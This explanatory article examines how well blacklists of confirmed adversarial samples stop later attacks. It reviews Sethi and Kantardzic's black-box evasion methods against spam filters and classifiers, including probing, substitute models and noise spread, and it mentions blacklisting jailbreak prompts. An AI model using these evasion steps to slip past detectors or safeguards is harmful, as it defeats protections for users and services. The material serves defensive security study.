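# Blacklisting detected adversarial samples: how far a blacklist generalises to nearby attacks

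## What is a blacklist of adversarial samples?

An adversarial sample is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output, such as a spam message that a mail filter labels legitimate or an altered photograph that an image classifier puts in the wrong category. A blacklist of adversarial samples is a list of inputs confirmed as attacks. The system compares each new input with the entries on the list and blocks it if it is identical or close enough to one of them.

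Blacklisting was used in security before machine learning was. Antivirus programs compare files with the signatures of known viruses, and mail servers refuse connections from listed addresses. A blacklist can also screen inputs to a fraud detector, an image classifier or a language model. For a language model, an entry might be a jailbreak prompt, which is text written to make the model produce content it should refuse. Adding an entry takes moments, whereas retraining a model takes time and new labelled data. The protection an entry gives depends on how closely the next attack resembles it.

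### A spammer and a filter

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that has learned from past mail to sort messages into legitimate and malicious. A spammer cannot inspect its code or training data, but can open an account on the same service, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, describe such an attacker, who knows roughly which features the filter uses but not what type of model it is, and has a limited number of trials, each of which returns only accept or reject. The spammer can start with an ordinary email from their own inbox and proceed by trial and error. Testing two messages that differ only in the word "SALE" shows whether that word matters to the filter. If it does, the spammer writes "SA1E", which a human reads the same way.

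An attacker will eventually get a message past the filter, and the same message will keep passing until someone changes the filter. The simplest attack is therefore to keep sending it. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, consider this attack and set it aside. It guarantees false negatives (malicious inputs that the classifier labels legitimate), but the defender can stop it by blacklisting that one message. They count only attackers who vary their inputs as serious.

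Such an attacker runs an attack campaign, a series of inputs generated from one body of knowledge about the target. The campaign must contain many more inputs than the test messages used to prepare it, or the preparation would not be worthwhile. Its spread, which research papers usually call diversity, is how far apart its inputs lie. The inputs need not resemble any particular original. In image recognition, an adversarial sample is typically a normal picture with small changes, and Sethi and Kantardzic call attacks that disguise chosen inputs in this way targeted. They study indiscriminate attacks, in which any input that gets through will do. A blacklist relies on the distance between attacks, so it can catch a targeted attack that is far from its original and miss an indiscriminate attack that has no original.

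The defender has to learn that the message was spam, perhaps from a recipient's complaint or an analyst's review of a sample of delivered mail. Sethi and Kantardzic assume that this information arrives over time. Until it does, the list is no help against the attack. *Unmasking the Phishermen*, a paper on detecting phishing (the use of fake websites to steal passwords and other personal data), says that even predictive lists cannot withstand these zero-hour attacks.

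The source of the confirmation matters more here than for most blacklists, because an adversarial sample is by definition an input that the classifier got wrong. The classifier's own verdicts will never put it on the list, so the evidence has to come from a person or a second detector. By contrast, *PhishMatch* (2021) describes a browser extension that blacklists domains it has already classed as phishing, which saves repeated work and applies the verdict to other pages on the same domain.

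### Four choices

A blacklist's behaviour depends on the form in which it stores attacks, how it measures distance, the match radius (the distance from an entry within which it blocks inputs), and what happens after a match.

A blacklist can store each sample as the raw input, a hash or an embedding. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from the input. With the cryptographic hashes that security software commonly uses, changing one comma produces an unrelated fingerprint, so a list of such hashes can match only exact copies. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that inputs with similar meanings get similar numbers. Karapiperis, Feretzakis and Mitropoulos (2026) write in *PhishCluster* that existing systems are already good at finding web addresses that are semantically similar to a known malicious one. The feature extractor is the function,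 whether a hash, encoder or embedding model, that turns an input into the form in which the system measures distance.

A blacklist that stores a coarse form of each sample can generalise without measuring distance. *PhishMatch* stores only the domain of each phishing page, in a hash map, and looks for an identical domain, so one entry blocks every page on that domain, including pages nobody has reported yet.

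Distance can mean the straight-line distance between two rows of numbers, the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, or the angle between two embeddings. None of these is the distance a human reader would perceive. "SALE" and "SA1E" differ by one edit, but a feature extractor that counts whole words makes them as different as "SALE" and "Tuesday".

Writing φ for the feature extractor, *d* for the distance, *r* for the match radius and *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ for the entries, the rule is to block a new input *x* whenever

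min over *i* of *d*(φ(*x*), φ(*b*ᵢ)) ≤ *r*.

Exact matching (*r* = 0) blocks an input only if it is identical to an entry. If φ discards information, as the domain lookup does, different raw inputs can have the same stored form. Approximate matching is the case *r* > 0.

The last part of a blacklist is the action the system takes when an input matches an entry. The system can reject only that input, as *PhishMatch* does when it stops the page from loading and shows a warning. A service with user accounts can also ban the sender. A ban stops the account's next attack even if it looks nothing like the last one, and the spammer then has to pay for a new account. But a ban also makes a mistaken match do far more harm to a legitimate customer, who loses the account over one message. A match radius that is tolerable for rejecting messages may be much too wide for banning people.

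### A worked example

Suppose the filter reduces every message to two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the amount of text in capital letters and one for the number of links. The blacklist has one entry, a confirmed spam message at (0.20, 0.40). Four more messages arrive, and the filter alone would deliver all of them.

| Message | Features | Distance from entry | Exact matching | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
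|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same spam again | (0.20, 0.40) | 0 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Spam with light edits | (0.23, 0.44) | 0.05 | delivered | blocked | blocked |
| Spam written afresh | (0.50, 0.80) | 0.50 | delivered | delivered | delivered |
| A shop's newsletter | (0.26, 0.32) | 0.10 | delivered | delivered | blocked |

Distances are measured in a straight line, so the edited spam is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 from the blacklisted entry. Exact matching blocks only identical copies, so the spammer can escape it by changing either number even slightly. Blocking everything within 0.08 of the entry also catches the edited spam. Increasing the radius to 0.12 catches no more spam but also blocks the newsletter.

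Coverage is the share of new, otherwise successful attacks that the blacklist stops. In this example, it is one in three for exact matching and two in three for either radius. If a fraction *s* of attacks gets past the classifier and the blacklist has coverage *c*, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve their aim, is *s*(1 − *c*). For example, if 90 in 100 spam messages get past the filter and coverage is one third, 60 still reach an inbox. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the system wrongly blocks.

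Real inputs have more than two features, and the same shift in every feature moves a sample farther when there are more of them. A shift of 0.05 in each of *d* features moves the sample a distance of 0.05 × √*d*. That is 0.07 for two features and 0.38 for the 57 features of Spambase, a public collection of email data on which Sethi and Kantardzic ran some of their attacks. They multiply the radius by √*d* to keep it comparable between datasets.

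### Searching a long list

Exact matching is fast however long the blacklist is, because a hash map goes straight to the place where an identical entry would be. Plain approximate matching is slower because the system has to compute the distance from each input to every entry. Locality-sensitive hashing recovers much of the lost speed by using hash functions that, unlike cryptographic ones, probably give nearby inputs the same value and distant inputs different values. One way to build such a function is to draw a random line through the feature space, cut the line into segments, and give each input the number of the segment onto which it projects.

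Two distant points can project onto the same segment of a single line by chance, so the system joins the segment numbers from several lines into one key and files each entry under its key. It builds several such tables from fresh random lines, so that a close pair separated in one table may still share a key in another. If two inputs agree on any one line with probability *p*, and there are *L* tables with *k* lines each, they share a key in at least one table with probability 1 − (1 − *p*ᵏ)ᴸ. For ten tables of ten lines, this probability is about 99 per cent for a close pair with *p* = 0.9 and about 1 per cent for a distant pair with *p* = 0.5. The system then computes true distances only to the few entries that share a key with the new input. It occasionally misses an input that lies inside the match radius.

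### Confirmed attacks and recent queries

A blacklist contains only confirmed attacks, so it may well be empty while the spammer is still testing. Hundreds of trial messages have gone in, but most were rejected or harmless, and nobody has complained about any of them. A stateful defence stores recent queries, flagged or not, and acts when a new one is too similar to a stored one. It can therefore respond to a run of test messages that differ by one word each time, before any attack has succeeded. However, most of the queries it stores come from ordinary users, who can also send near-identical messages, as when two colleagues forward the same invitation. The two defences are easy to confuse because they may use the same feature extractor and distance measure, but a blacklist match is evidence about the content of an input, while a match with a recent query is evidence about how somebody is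 using the system.

### From address lists to wrapped classifiers

The weakness of exact matching was familiar in computer security well before anyone applied blacklists to adversarial samples. *Unmasking the Phishermen* says that ordinary deny lists and DNS blocklists, which mail servers consult through the domain name system, are both limited to exact matches. The survey *Defending against Phishing Attacks* (2017) reports the same weakness in Google Safe Browsing, the list that Chrome and Firefox use, where a small change to a listed web address prevents a match.

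*PhishNet* (Prakash, Kumar and colleagues, 2010) starts from the observation that phishers mostly make simple changes to addresses they have already used. The report on the underlying research project, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, adds that malicious addresses tend to occur in groups, either because they are spelled alike or because their host names lead to the same machine.

One half of PhishNet predicts new entries. Five rules generate variants of each listed address:

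- replace the top-level domain, so that a .com address becomes a .net one;
- combine addresses with a similar directory structure;
- combine addresses whose hosts share an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the network;
- substitute the query string, the part after the question mark;
- replace one brand name with another.

This process found about 18,000 further phishing addresses from 6,000 new blacklist entries. The other half is an approximate matcher, which splits an address into its components and compares each one separately with the blacklist. Prakash and colleagues report 3 per cent false positives and 5 per cent false negatives for it.

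Those figures are good, but they come from an easy case. A web address has a rigid structure with only a few parts that can change, and the phishers behind the 2010 feeds had no reason to evade a system that was still being invented. The text of an email can't be reduced to a similarly short list of variants. Sethi and Kantardzic cite *PhishNet* for the claim that modern blacklists rely on techniques such as locality-sensitive hashing, but its abstract describes component-by-component comparison, which depends on knowing how an address is put together.

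*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013), a workshop paper about malware detectors whose inputs keep changing as adversaries release new malware, extends the blacklist from web addresses to learned classifiers. A learning algorithm may misclassify even its own training examples. Designers accept this because a model with zero training error often generalises poorly and because some training labels are wrong. A defender who adds yesterday's spam to the training set may therefore find that the retrained filter still delivers it. Kantchelian and colleagues wrap the learning algorithm in a blacklist and a whitelist (inputs confirmed as harmless), so that high-impact cases are classified correctly whatever the model has learned. Baqazi's course slides, which summarise the paper under the same title, place the blacklist under the heading of responsiveness.

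Their experiments also bear on how to test such a list. In one, they split a malware collection at mid-April, with 60,000 malicious programs in each period, and trained classifiers while keeping the false positive rate under 1 per cent. According to Baqazi, they concluded that an evaluation should respect the order in which samples appeared and avoid random cross-validation, which mixes old and new samples between training and test sets. A random split can make a blacklist look better at catching future attacks than it is, because near-copies from the same week can end up in both sets.

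Sethi and Kantardzic cite the 2013 paper for blacklisting as a countermeasure, and suggest that a list with heuristic matching could let a classifier recognise altered versions of known attacks. In their 2017 experiment, the defender first blacklists one batch of attacks, and the attacker, unaware of the list, then generates the next batch from the same knowledge.

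## How many repeat attacks did a blacklist stop when tested?

In that experiment, the blacklist stopped on average 45 per cent of the new attacks made with a simple method called Anchor Points. On eight of the ten datasets, it stopped none of those made with a more elaborate method called Reverse Engineering. Sethi and Kantardzic released the results in 2017 and published them in *Neurocomputing* in 2018. Their early test used classifiers that sort short rows of numbers. It measured the blacklist's effect directly, because they counted only attacks that the blacklist stopped and the classifier would have let through.

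Most of the paper is about how to attack classifiers, and it uses the blacklist near the end to show why an attacker should vary the inputs. Both results depend heavily on how each method generates its points.

### How the attacker prepares

Both methods follow a plan that Sethi and Kantardzic call Seed-Explore-Exploit. The attacker first finds a seed, an input that the classifier accepts. The attacker then explores by sending probes, or trial inputs, and noting which ones the classifier accepts. Finally, the attacker exploits these results by using them to generate a whole campaign of attacks, without first testing each attack on the classifier.

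Their example of exploration is an attack on a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to tell people from bots. This CAPTCHA measures the visitor's mouse speed and how long they take to click. The bot's author guesses that click time matters, looks up typical human reaction times and tries values from that range until the server lets the bot through.

In the experiments, the simulated attacker had no inbox to take a seed from, so it drew random points until the classifier accepted one. Reverse Engineering also needs a rejected point to start from. Finding seeds took 3 to 50 random draws on average, depending on the dataset. The attacker then explored with 1,000 probes and used the results to generate 2,000 attacks.

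### Anchor Points

The Anchor Points attack suits an attacker who wants to use a weakness before the defender can respond. The anchor points are inputs the attacker finds while exploring that the classifier accepts. For each probe, the attacker picks an anchor point at random, adds random noise to its features and submits the result. If the classifier accepts the new point, that point becomes an anchor point too.

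The amount of noise depends on how well the search is going. If the classifier has accepted *a* of the probes so far, the noise for probe number *i* has a standard deviation of

*R*ᵢ = 0.1 + 0.4 × *a*/*i*,

on features that run from 0 to 1. An attacker with 60 acceptances by the hundredth probe uses noise of 0.34, while one with only 10 uses noise of 0.14. The search therefore moves outward while it is succeeding and stays close to known good points while it is failing.

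To build the campaign, the attacker picks two anchor points at random for each attack, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both, and mixes them. If the two noisy points are *a*′ and *b*′, the attack is

λ*a*′ + (1 − λ)*b*′,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. This places the attack somewhere on the straight line between the two points. Suppose the noisy points are (0.25, 0.35) and (0.58, 0.90), and λ is 0.25. The attack is then at about (0.50, 0.76), a place that the attacker may never have probed. The mixing step comes from SMOTE, a technique for making extra training examples when one class in a dataset is rare.

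Mixing accepted inputs reliably produces another accepted input when the accepted region is convex, meaning that the line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A linear classifier's accepted region is always convex because a single flat boundary divides the feature space, so only the noise can push an attack across. This probably explains much of why Anchor Points did so well against linear classifiers.

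### Reverse Engineering

In a Reverse Engineering attack, the attacker tries to learn where the classifier's boundary runs. They pick one accepted and one rejected point. The boundary must cross the line between these points, so the attacker goes to the midpoint and then moves a random distance of up to 0.25 at right angles to the line.

With two features, this is easy to picture. If the classifier accepts (0.20, 0.40) and rejects (0.80, 0.40), the midpoint is (0.50, 0.40) and the sideways step goes up or down, perhaps to (0.50, 0.55). With more features there are many sideways directions. The attacker chooses one by taking a random vector **r** and subtracting the part of it that lies along the line. If **v** is the difference between the accepted and the rejected point, the direction is

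**r** − (**r**·**v** / **v**·**v**) **v**.

This is the Gram-Schmidt process from linear algebra. The attacker submits the new point and adds it to the accepted or rejected pile, depending on the answer. The attacker then draws pairs for later probes from the growing piles, so the probes collect near the boundary and spread out along it. Sethi and Kantardzic adapted the procedure for an attacker from active learning, the study of how to choose the examples most worth labelling.

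After probing the defender's classifier 1,000 times, the attacker uses the results to train a substitute for it. The substitute is a linear support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with a flat boundary placed to leave a wide gap between them. The attacker then runs the Anchor Points search against the substitute. Because the substitute runs on the attacker's own machine, the attacker can probe it freely without the defender seeing.

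The attacker again generates the final campaign by adding noise and mixing, but raises the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5. That much noise would be risky without the substitute model, which lets the attacker check the points before sending them.

### Evasion before the blacklist

Sethi and Kantardzic ran both methods on ten datasets, each with two classes. Three come from security: Spambase, the KDD99 collection of normal and hostile network connections, and a set of mouse movements for the CAPTCHA task. The other seven are for standard machine-learning tasks, such as telling a handwritten 0 from an 8. The defender's classifier was also a linear support vector machine. The results are averages over 30 runs.

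The table gives the classifier's accuracy on ordinary data, the share of Anchor Points probes it accepted, and the share of each campaign that got past it. The last column gives the match radius for the later blacklist test, calculated from the number of features.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy | Probes accepted | Anchor Points evasion | Reverse Engineering evasion | Match radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
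| Digits08 | 16 | 98% | 63% | 96% | 93% | 0.40 |
| Credit | 61 | 79% | 71% | 98% | 80% | 0.78 |
| Cancer | 10 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.32 |
| Qsar | 41 | 87% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0.64 |
| Sonar | 60 | 88% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 0.77 |
| Theorem | 51 | 72% | 67% | 97% | 87% | 0.71 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 78% | 50% | 98% | 95% | 0.28 |
| Spambase | 57 | 91% | 50% | 93% | 71% | 0.75 |
| KDD99 | 41 | 99% | 91% | 99% | 93% | 0.64 |
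| CAPTCHA | 26 | 100% | 92% | 99% | 97% | 0.51 |

On average, 97.7 per cent of Anchor Points attacks and 91.2 per cent of Reverse Engineering attacks got through. High accuracy on ordinary data gave almost no protection. For example, the CAPTCHA classifier made practically no mistakes on its own data, but at least 97 per cent of each type of attack got past it.

Attacks could succeed even when the substitute model was a very poor copy of the classifier. On Qsar, the substitute classified only 42 per cent of the original data correctly, which is worse than chance, yet 99 per cent of the attacks worked. Sethi and Kantardzic explain that the attacker only needs to find enough inputs that the classifier accepts, not reproduce the whole classifier. Another reason is that the Qsar classifier accepted 99 per cent of the Anchor Points probes, so nearly every point the attacker tried was already a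 successful attack. The same is true of Cancer and Sonar, so the evasion rates on these three datasets mostly reflect how much of the feature space the classifier accepts.

Reverse Engineering did worst on Spambase and Credit. Evasion rose to about 85 per cent after roughly 1,500 exploration probes, and further probes made little difference.

The defender's choice of classifier mattered more. Sethi and Kantardzic repeated the attacks against four non-linear classifiers while keeping the attacker's substitute model linear. The average evasion rate for Anchor Points, calculated from their results, ranged from 83 per cent against a decision tree (a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features) to 97 per cent against a nearest-neighbour classifier. For Reverse Engineering, the corresponding averages were 62 and 93 per cent.

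The decision tree trained on Spambase let through 8 per cent of Anchor Points attacks and 11 per cent of Reverse Engineering attacks. It relied on a few key features, and the attacker, not knowing which ones, spread the changes over all 57. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, let through 99 and 98 per cent on the same data. Sethi and colleagues say the low rates on decision trees need further investigation. Against Google's Cloud Prediction API, a commercial service, at least 97 per cent of attacks by either method succeeded on each of the three security datasets.

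### Adding the blacklist

The blacklist test has three steps:

1. The attacker explores with 1,000 probes and sends a first campaign of 2,000 attacks.
2. The defender learns about these attacks over time and puts all 2,000 on the list.
3. The attacker, who does not know about the list, generates another 2,000 attacks from the same anchor points or the same substitute model.

The list blocks a new attack if it lies within 0.1 × √*d* of any entry, where *d* is the number of features. Sethi and Kantardzic then take the new attacks that evade the classifier and calculate the share that the list blocks, which is its coverage. They intend the test to imitate filters built on locality-sensitive hashing, but their rule compares true distances and so catches a few more matches. They don't specify the defender's classifier for this test, but it was probably the linear one from the main experiments.

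The blacklist stopped 45 per cent of Anchor Points attacks on average, but no Reverse Engineering attacks on eight datasets. The two exceptions appear to be Diabetes and Cancer, the datasets with the fewest features, judging by the distances between neighbouring attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute the difference to the greater spread of the Reverse Engineering attacks.

Anchor Points is the better method against a classifier alone, but Reverse Engineering is clearly better once a blacklist is added. At the evasion rates given earlier, about 1,950 of 2,000 new Anchor Points attacks would get past the classifier. The blacklist would stop about 880 of those, leaving roughly 1,070, or 54 per cent of the 2,000. This estimate is only approximate because it multiplies averages taken over different datasets. Reverse Engineering attacks get past the classifier about 91 per cent of the time on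 average, and on most datasets the blacklist stops none of them.

Attackers can switch to Reverse Engineering with little extra effort. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend it to patient attackers with a large probing budget, but in the blacklist test both methods had the same 1,000 probes. Reverse Engineering did require some extra programming and a rejected seed point, and its evasion rate was somewhat lower. A defender still can't assume that most attackers would be unable to use it.

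The 45 per cent figure also excludes the first campaign, when the list was empty and nearly all of the 2,000 attacks got past the classifier. Over both campaigns, the list stopped less than a quarter of the Anchor Points attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The list would help more if the attacker kept drawing from the same anchor points for a third and fourth campaign, and not at all if the attacker stopped after one.

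### How much weight the figures can bear

The simulated blacklist contains all 2,000 earlier attacks, whereas a real defender would miss some. With those entries missing, coverage could only stay the same or fall. But the list also does not grow during the second campaign, and a defender who kept adding confirmed attacks might have caught more of the later ones. Neither the attacker nor the defender adapts during the test, and the net effect of these simplifications on the 45 per cent is hard to guess.

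Sethi and Kantardzic write that they chose the match radius to balance the attacks stopped against false positives, but they give no false positive rate for it. If the radius blocks many legitimate inputs, the 45 per cent overstates the list's usefulness, because nobody could run such a list. If it blocks hardly any, the defender could widen the radius, and the zeros for Reverse Engineering would understate what a blacklist can stop. They argue that widening the radius would not be a practical answer to Reverse Engineering because of the extra false alarms, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

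A more basic problem is that any point the classifier accepts counts as a successful attack, whether or not an attacker could use it. Seven of the ten datasets involve no attacker, and "malicious" is just the name of one of the two classes. A successful attack on Digits08 is a row of 16 numbers that the classifier assigns to the "legitimate" class, even if it doesn't look like a digit.

The same problem matters more in the security datasets. Real emails score close to zero on most Spambase features, with a few scoring much higher, so a random point from the middle of the range resembles almost no real email. The datasets can also contain yes-or-no columns coded as 0 or 1, because Sethi and Kantardzic converted categories into that form. Their published pseudocode adds continuous noise to the features without rounding the result, so an attack could have the value 0.37 in a column where real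 data has only 0 or 1. Even when the values are possible, an attacker still has to write a sales email that produces them.

This limitation is common in the field. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that one attack generates only feature vectors, not actual samples. In a blacklist test, this probably gives the simulated attacker too much freedom, because working spam occupies a smaller part of the feature space than all the points a classifier will accept. If the attacks had to stay inside that part, they might lie closer together, and a blacklist would stop more of them. But real spammers can also switch to a completely different pitch, which noise around old points does not imitate. The zeros are good evidence that a blacklist can fail completely against widely scattered points, but weaker evidence about how widely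 real campaigns scatter.

Sethi and Kantardzic are inconsistent about how much they have shown. They describe the test as synthetic and meant to highlight the effect of diversity, and they do not claim that the list is a concrete defence. But in the introduction, they say that their analysis demonstrates that blacklisting measures such as those of Kantchelian and colleagues are ineffective against diverse reverse-engineering attacks. The more modest description fits the evidence better, because the simulation tests only a fixed list with one match radius.

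No later study appears to have repeated the blacklist test, on these or other datasets. The closest follow-up is *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), in which Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues reuse Anchor Points to compare classifier designs. They argue that a strict classifier, which accepts only a narrow range of inputs, is harder to get past but leaves the defender worse off afterwards, because the attacks that do get through lie among the legitimate data, where they are hard to detect and to separate out in retraining. A blacklist would have the same problem, since an entry surrounded by legitimate inputs would also block the ones near it. For image classifiers, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also reports fewer detections when the attacker's queries are more diverse, but it tests a stateful defence, not a blacklist.

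A repeat of the test would need to change the size of the attackers' noise relative to the blacklist's match radius. The Anchor Points attacker added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of *d* features, which moves an anchor point by about 0.1 × √*d*, the same distance as the match radius. The Reverse Engineering attacker used noise five times as large, and Sethi and colleagues say in the companion paper that this is why its attacks are more diverse. The gap between 45 per cent and zero may be due less to the attacker's knowledge of the boundary than to the extra noise this knowledge let the attacker use. Sethi and Kantardzic ran Anchor Points with more noise on three datasets, but they measured only evasion and spread, without a blacklist in place.

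## Why does the spread of attack points limit coverage?

The attacker chooses how far apart to place the attacks. When inputs have many features, a fairly small increase in noise can put nearly every new attack outside the match radius of every old one.

### Three measures of spread

Sethi and Kantardzic measure spread in three ways, counting only the attacks that got past the classifier. The standard deviation of *n* attacks *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ around their mean μ is

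σ = √( ∑ᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖² / (*n* − 1) ).

By this formula, σ should grow with the number of features, but the published values are much the same for 8 features as for 60, so they are probably averages per feature. The formula measures how far a campaign extends, but not how its points are arranged. In one illustration, σ differs by only 0.002 between 100 points scattered over a plane and 100 closely packed points, although a blacklist would work far better against the packed points.

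The mean distance from each attack to its five nearest neighbours does separate the two cases. Writing NNₖ(*x*) for the *k*th nearest neighbour of *x*, it is

(1/5*n*) ∑ᵢ ∑ₖ ‖*x*ᵢ − NNₖ(*x*ᵢ)‖, with *k* running from 1 to 5.

This is 0.071 for the scattered points and 0.017 for the packed ones. It doesn't reflect the distance between groups, because a point in a tight group has all its neighbours close by, however far away the other groups are.

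The third measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points into one network. A tree on *n* points has *n* − 1 links, so the mean link is

(total length of the tree) / (*n* − 1).

The tree includes long links between groups, but only a few. The same average could come from a few long links or many moderate ones.

Sethi and Kantardzic plot the tree measure beside their blacklist results, but neighbour distance is more directly related to coverage. Both campaigns use the same knowledge, so a new attack is about as far from its nearest neighbours among the 2,000 entries as an old attack was from its nearest neighbours among the other 1,999. Once a group of attacks has entries in it, its distance from other groups doesn't affect coverage. The ideal measure would be the share of attacks whose nearest entry lies inside the radius. A mean over five neighbours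 overstates the distance to the nearest one and hides the variation between attacks.

The standard deviation can be lower for attacks that lie farther apart. On Spambase, the Anchor Points attacks on Google's prediction service had a lower σ than those on the linear classifier (0.216 against 0.233), but were farther from their neighbours (1.32 against 0.96). The published tree figures may also understate the spread of less successful campaigns, because Sethi and Kantardzic probably divided the length of the tree by the number of attacks sent, not the number that succeeded. On Sonar, where 98 per cent of Reverse Engineering attacks got through, the mean link is 2.10 and the neighbour distance 2.22. On Spambase, where only 71 per cent got through, the figures are 1.39 and 2.04.

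### The distance between two variants

Suppose an attacker makes every attack by adding fresh noise to one successful input *a*. The noise in each of the *d* features is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation *s*. Two attacks are then *a* + *s***u** and *a* + *s***v**, where **u** and **v** are vectors of *d* standard normal numbers.

Subtracting one attack from the other cancels *a* and leaves *s*(**u** − **v**). The difference has a variance of 2*s*² in each feature, so the squared distance averages 2*s*²*d*, and the distance itself is about

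*s*√(2*d*).

The squared distance between two variants, divided by 2*s*², follows the chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of *d* squared standard normal numbers. Its standard deviation is √(2*d*), which corresponds to a variation of about *s* in the distance itself, however many features there are. The typical distance between variants therefore grows with √*d*, but the variation around it does not.

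The match radius in the 2017 test, *r*√*d*, grows at the same rate. One entry catches one new variant with probability

P( χ²(*d*) ≤ *d* × *r*²/2*s*² ).

As *d* increases, this probability approaches 1 if *r* is greater than *s*√2 and 0 if *r* is smaller. For Anchor Points, *s* and *r* were both 0.1, so *r* was below the threshold of 0.141 and the probability is P(χ²(*d*) ≤ *d*/2).

| Features | Match radius | Typical distance between variants | Chance that one entry catches a new variant | Entries for 50% coverage, assuming independence |
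|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 14% | 5 |
| 26 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.6% | 43 |
| 60 | 0.77 | 1.10 | 0.04% | about 1,660 |

These figures are calculated from the test's settings and are not results that Sethi and Kantardzic report. The radius is 71 per cent of the typical distance in every row. With 8 features, the radius is 0.12 shorter than the typical distance, which is about one standard deviation, so many pairs are close enough to fall within it. With 60 features, the difference is 0.32, more than three standard deviations, so very few pairs are close enough.

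The threshold also helps the defender. With 8 features, raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.16 would increase the chance that one entry catches a new variant from 14 per cent to about 75 per cent. With 60 features, the chance would rise from 0.04 per cent to about 93 per cent. Whether a defender can use the wider radius depends on where the legitimate inputs lie.

The last column comes from setting 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to one half, where *p* is the chance that a single entry catches the attack and *n* is the number of entries. This is too optimistic because it treats the entries as independent. Many entries can catch an attack near *a* but hardly any can catch one farther out, so extra entries often catch attacks that the list would have stopped anyway. With 8 features, allowing for this raises the number of entries needed only from five to six, but with 60 features the number rises to roughly 7,000.

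### Neighbour distances in the 2017 test

The next table compares the match radius with the mean distance to the five nearest neighbours. The distances come from Sethi and Kantardzic, who do not make this comparison.

| Dataset | Features | Match radius | Anchor Points neighbour distance | Reverse Engineering neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Cancer | 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
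| Digits08 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| CAPTCHA | 26 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Qsar | 41 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.71 |
| KDD99 | 41 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 1.71 |
| Theorem | 51 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 1.96 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 2.04 |
| Sonar | 60 | 0.77 | 1.37 | 2.22 |
| Credit | 61 | 0.78 | 1.19 | 2.22 |

For Reverse Engineering attacks, the average distance to a neighbour is 1.3 times the radius on Diabetes and 2.9 times on Sonar. This fits well with the finding that a blacklist stopped none of these attacks on eight datasets.

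The Anchor Points distances don't rise as steadily, partly because the classifiers differ in how much they accept, and one that accepts less leaves the attacker less room. The Spambase classifier accepted far fewer probes than the Sonar classifier, and the Spambase attacks lay much closer together, even though Spambase has almost as many features.

The Anchor Points column is harder to reconcile with the 45 per cent of attacks that the blacklist stopped on average. Diabetes is the only dataset where the average neighbour lies inside the radius. On Cancer and Digits08 it lies about 20 per cent beyond the radius, and on Sonar 77 per cent. Some attacks must have had much closer neighbours than the average, but with 60 features, as in Sonar, distances usually vary too little for this to raise coverage much. The datasets with few features may account for much of the 45 per cent average.

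The derivation is idealised, because an Anchor Points attack mixes two noisy points instead of adding noise to one. An even mix averages out some of the noise, reducing its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.071. The threshold *s*√2 then equals *r*, so an entry would catch another even mix of the same two points about half the time. But the attacker had about 980 anchor points on Sonar, which make about 480,000 pairs, so very few of the 2,000 attacks share a pair. Attacks from different pairs lie much farther apart than noise alone would put them.

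The Reverse Engineering attacks are also less spread out than their noise setting of 0.5 suggests. After mixing, this noise alone should give a standard deviation of about 0.41 per feature, but the published values are all between 0.26 and 0.28. The program probably clipped each feature to the range from 0 to 1, which moves attacks closer together.

### How much room attackers have

An attacker can spread out attack points only if the classifier makes mistakes in many different places, which a linear classifier always does. Its decision depends only on how far the input lies along the one direction perpendicular to the boundary, so the attacker can move an accepted input in any of the other *d* − 1 directions, as far as the feature ranges allow, without changing the decision.

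The decision boundary of a neural network is curved, so researchers have to measure how many directions lead to adversarial samples. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made the first estimate in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* by looking for perturbations of one image that all fool the classifier and are at right angles to each other. They begin with the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error rises fastest. If an attack needs only a fraction α of the effect of a full step along the gradient, there can be up to 1/α² such perturbations, but no more than the number of features. An α of 0.2 allows up to 25 perturbations, and an α of 0.15 allows up to 44.

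On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples reports an average of 44 directions per image that fooled a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network, which helps an attacker who prepares on a substitute model, as in Reverse Engineering. An attacker can also combine directions, since random perturbations from the space they span fooled the first network 99 per cent of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the averages were only 15 directions and 2 that transferred.

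Two perturbations of length ℓ at right angles produce attacks that are ℓ√2 apart, but each attack is only ℓ from the original image. A blacklist entry centred on one attack therefore can't cover the other without also covering the original. If attacks are spread evenly over all directions in *k* dimensions and the entry's radius is ℓ, just enough to reach the original, one entry covers a third of the attacks when *k* is 2 but only about 0.5 per cent when *k* is 25.

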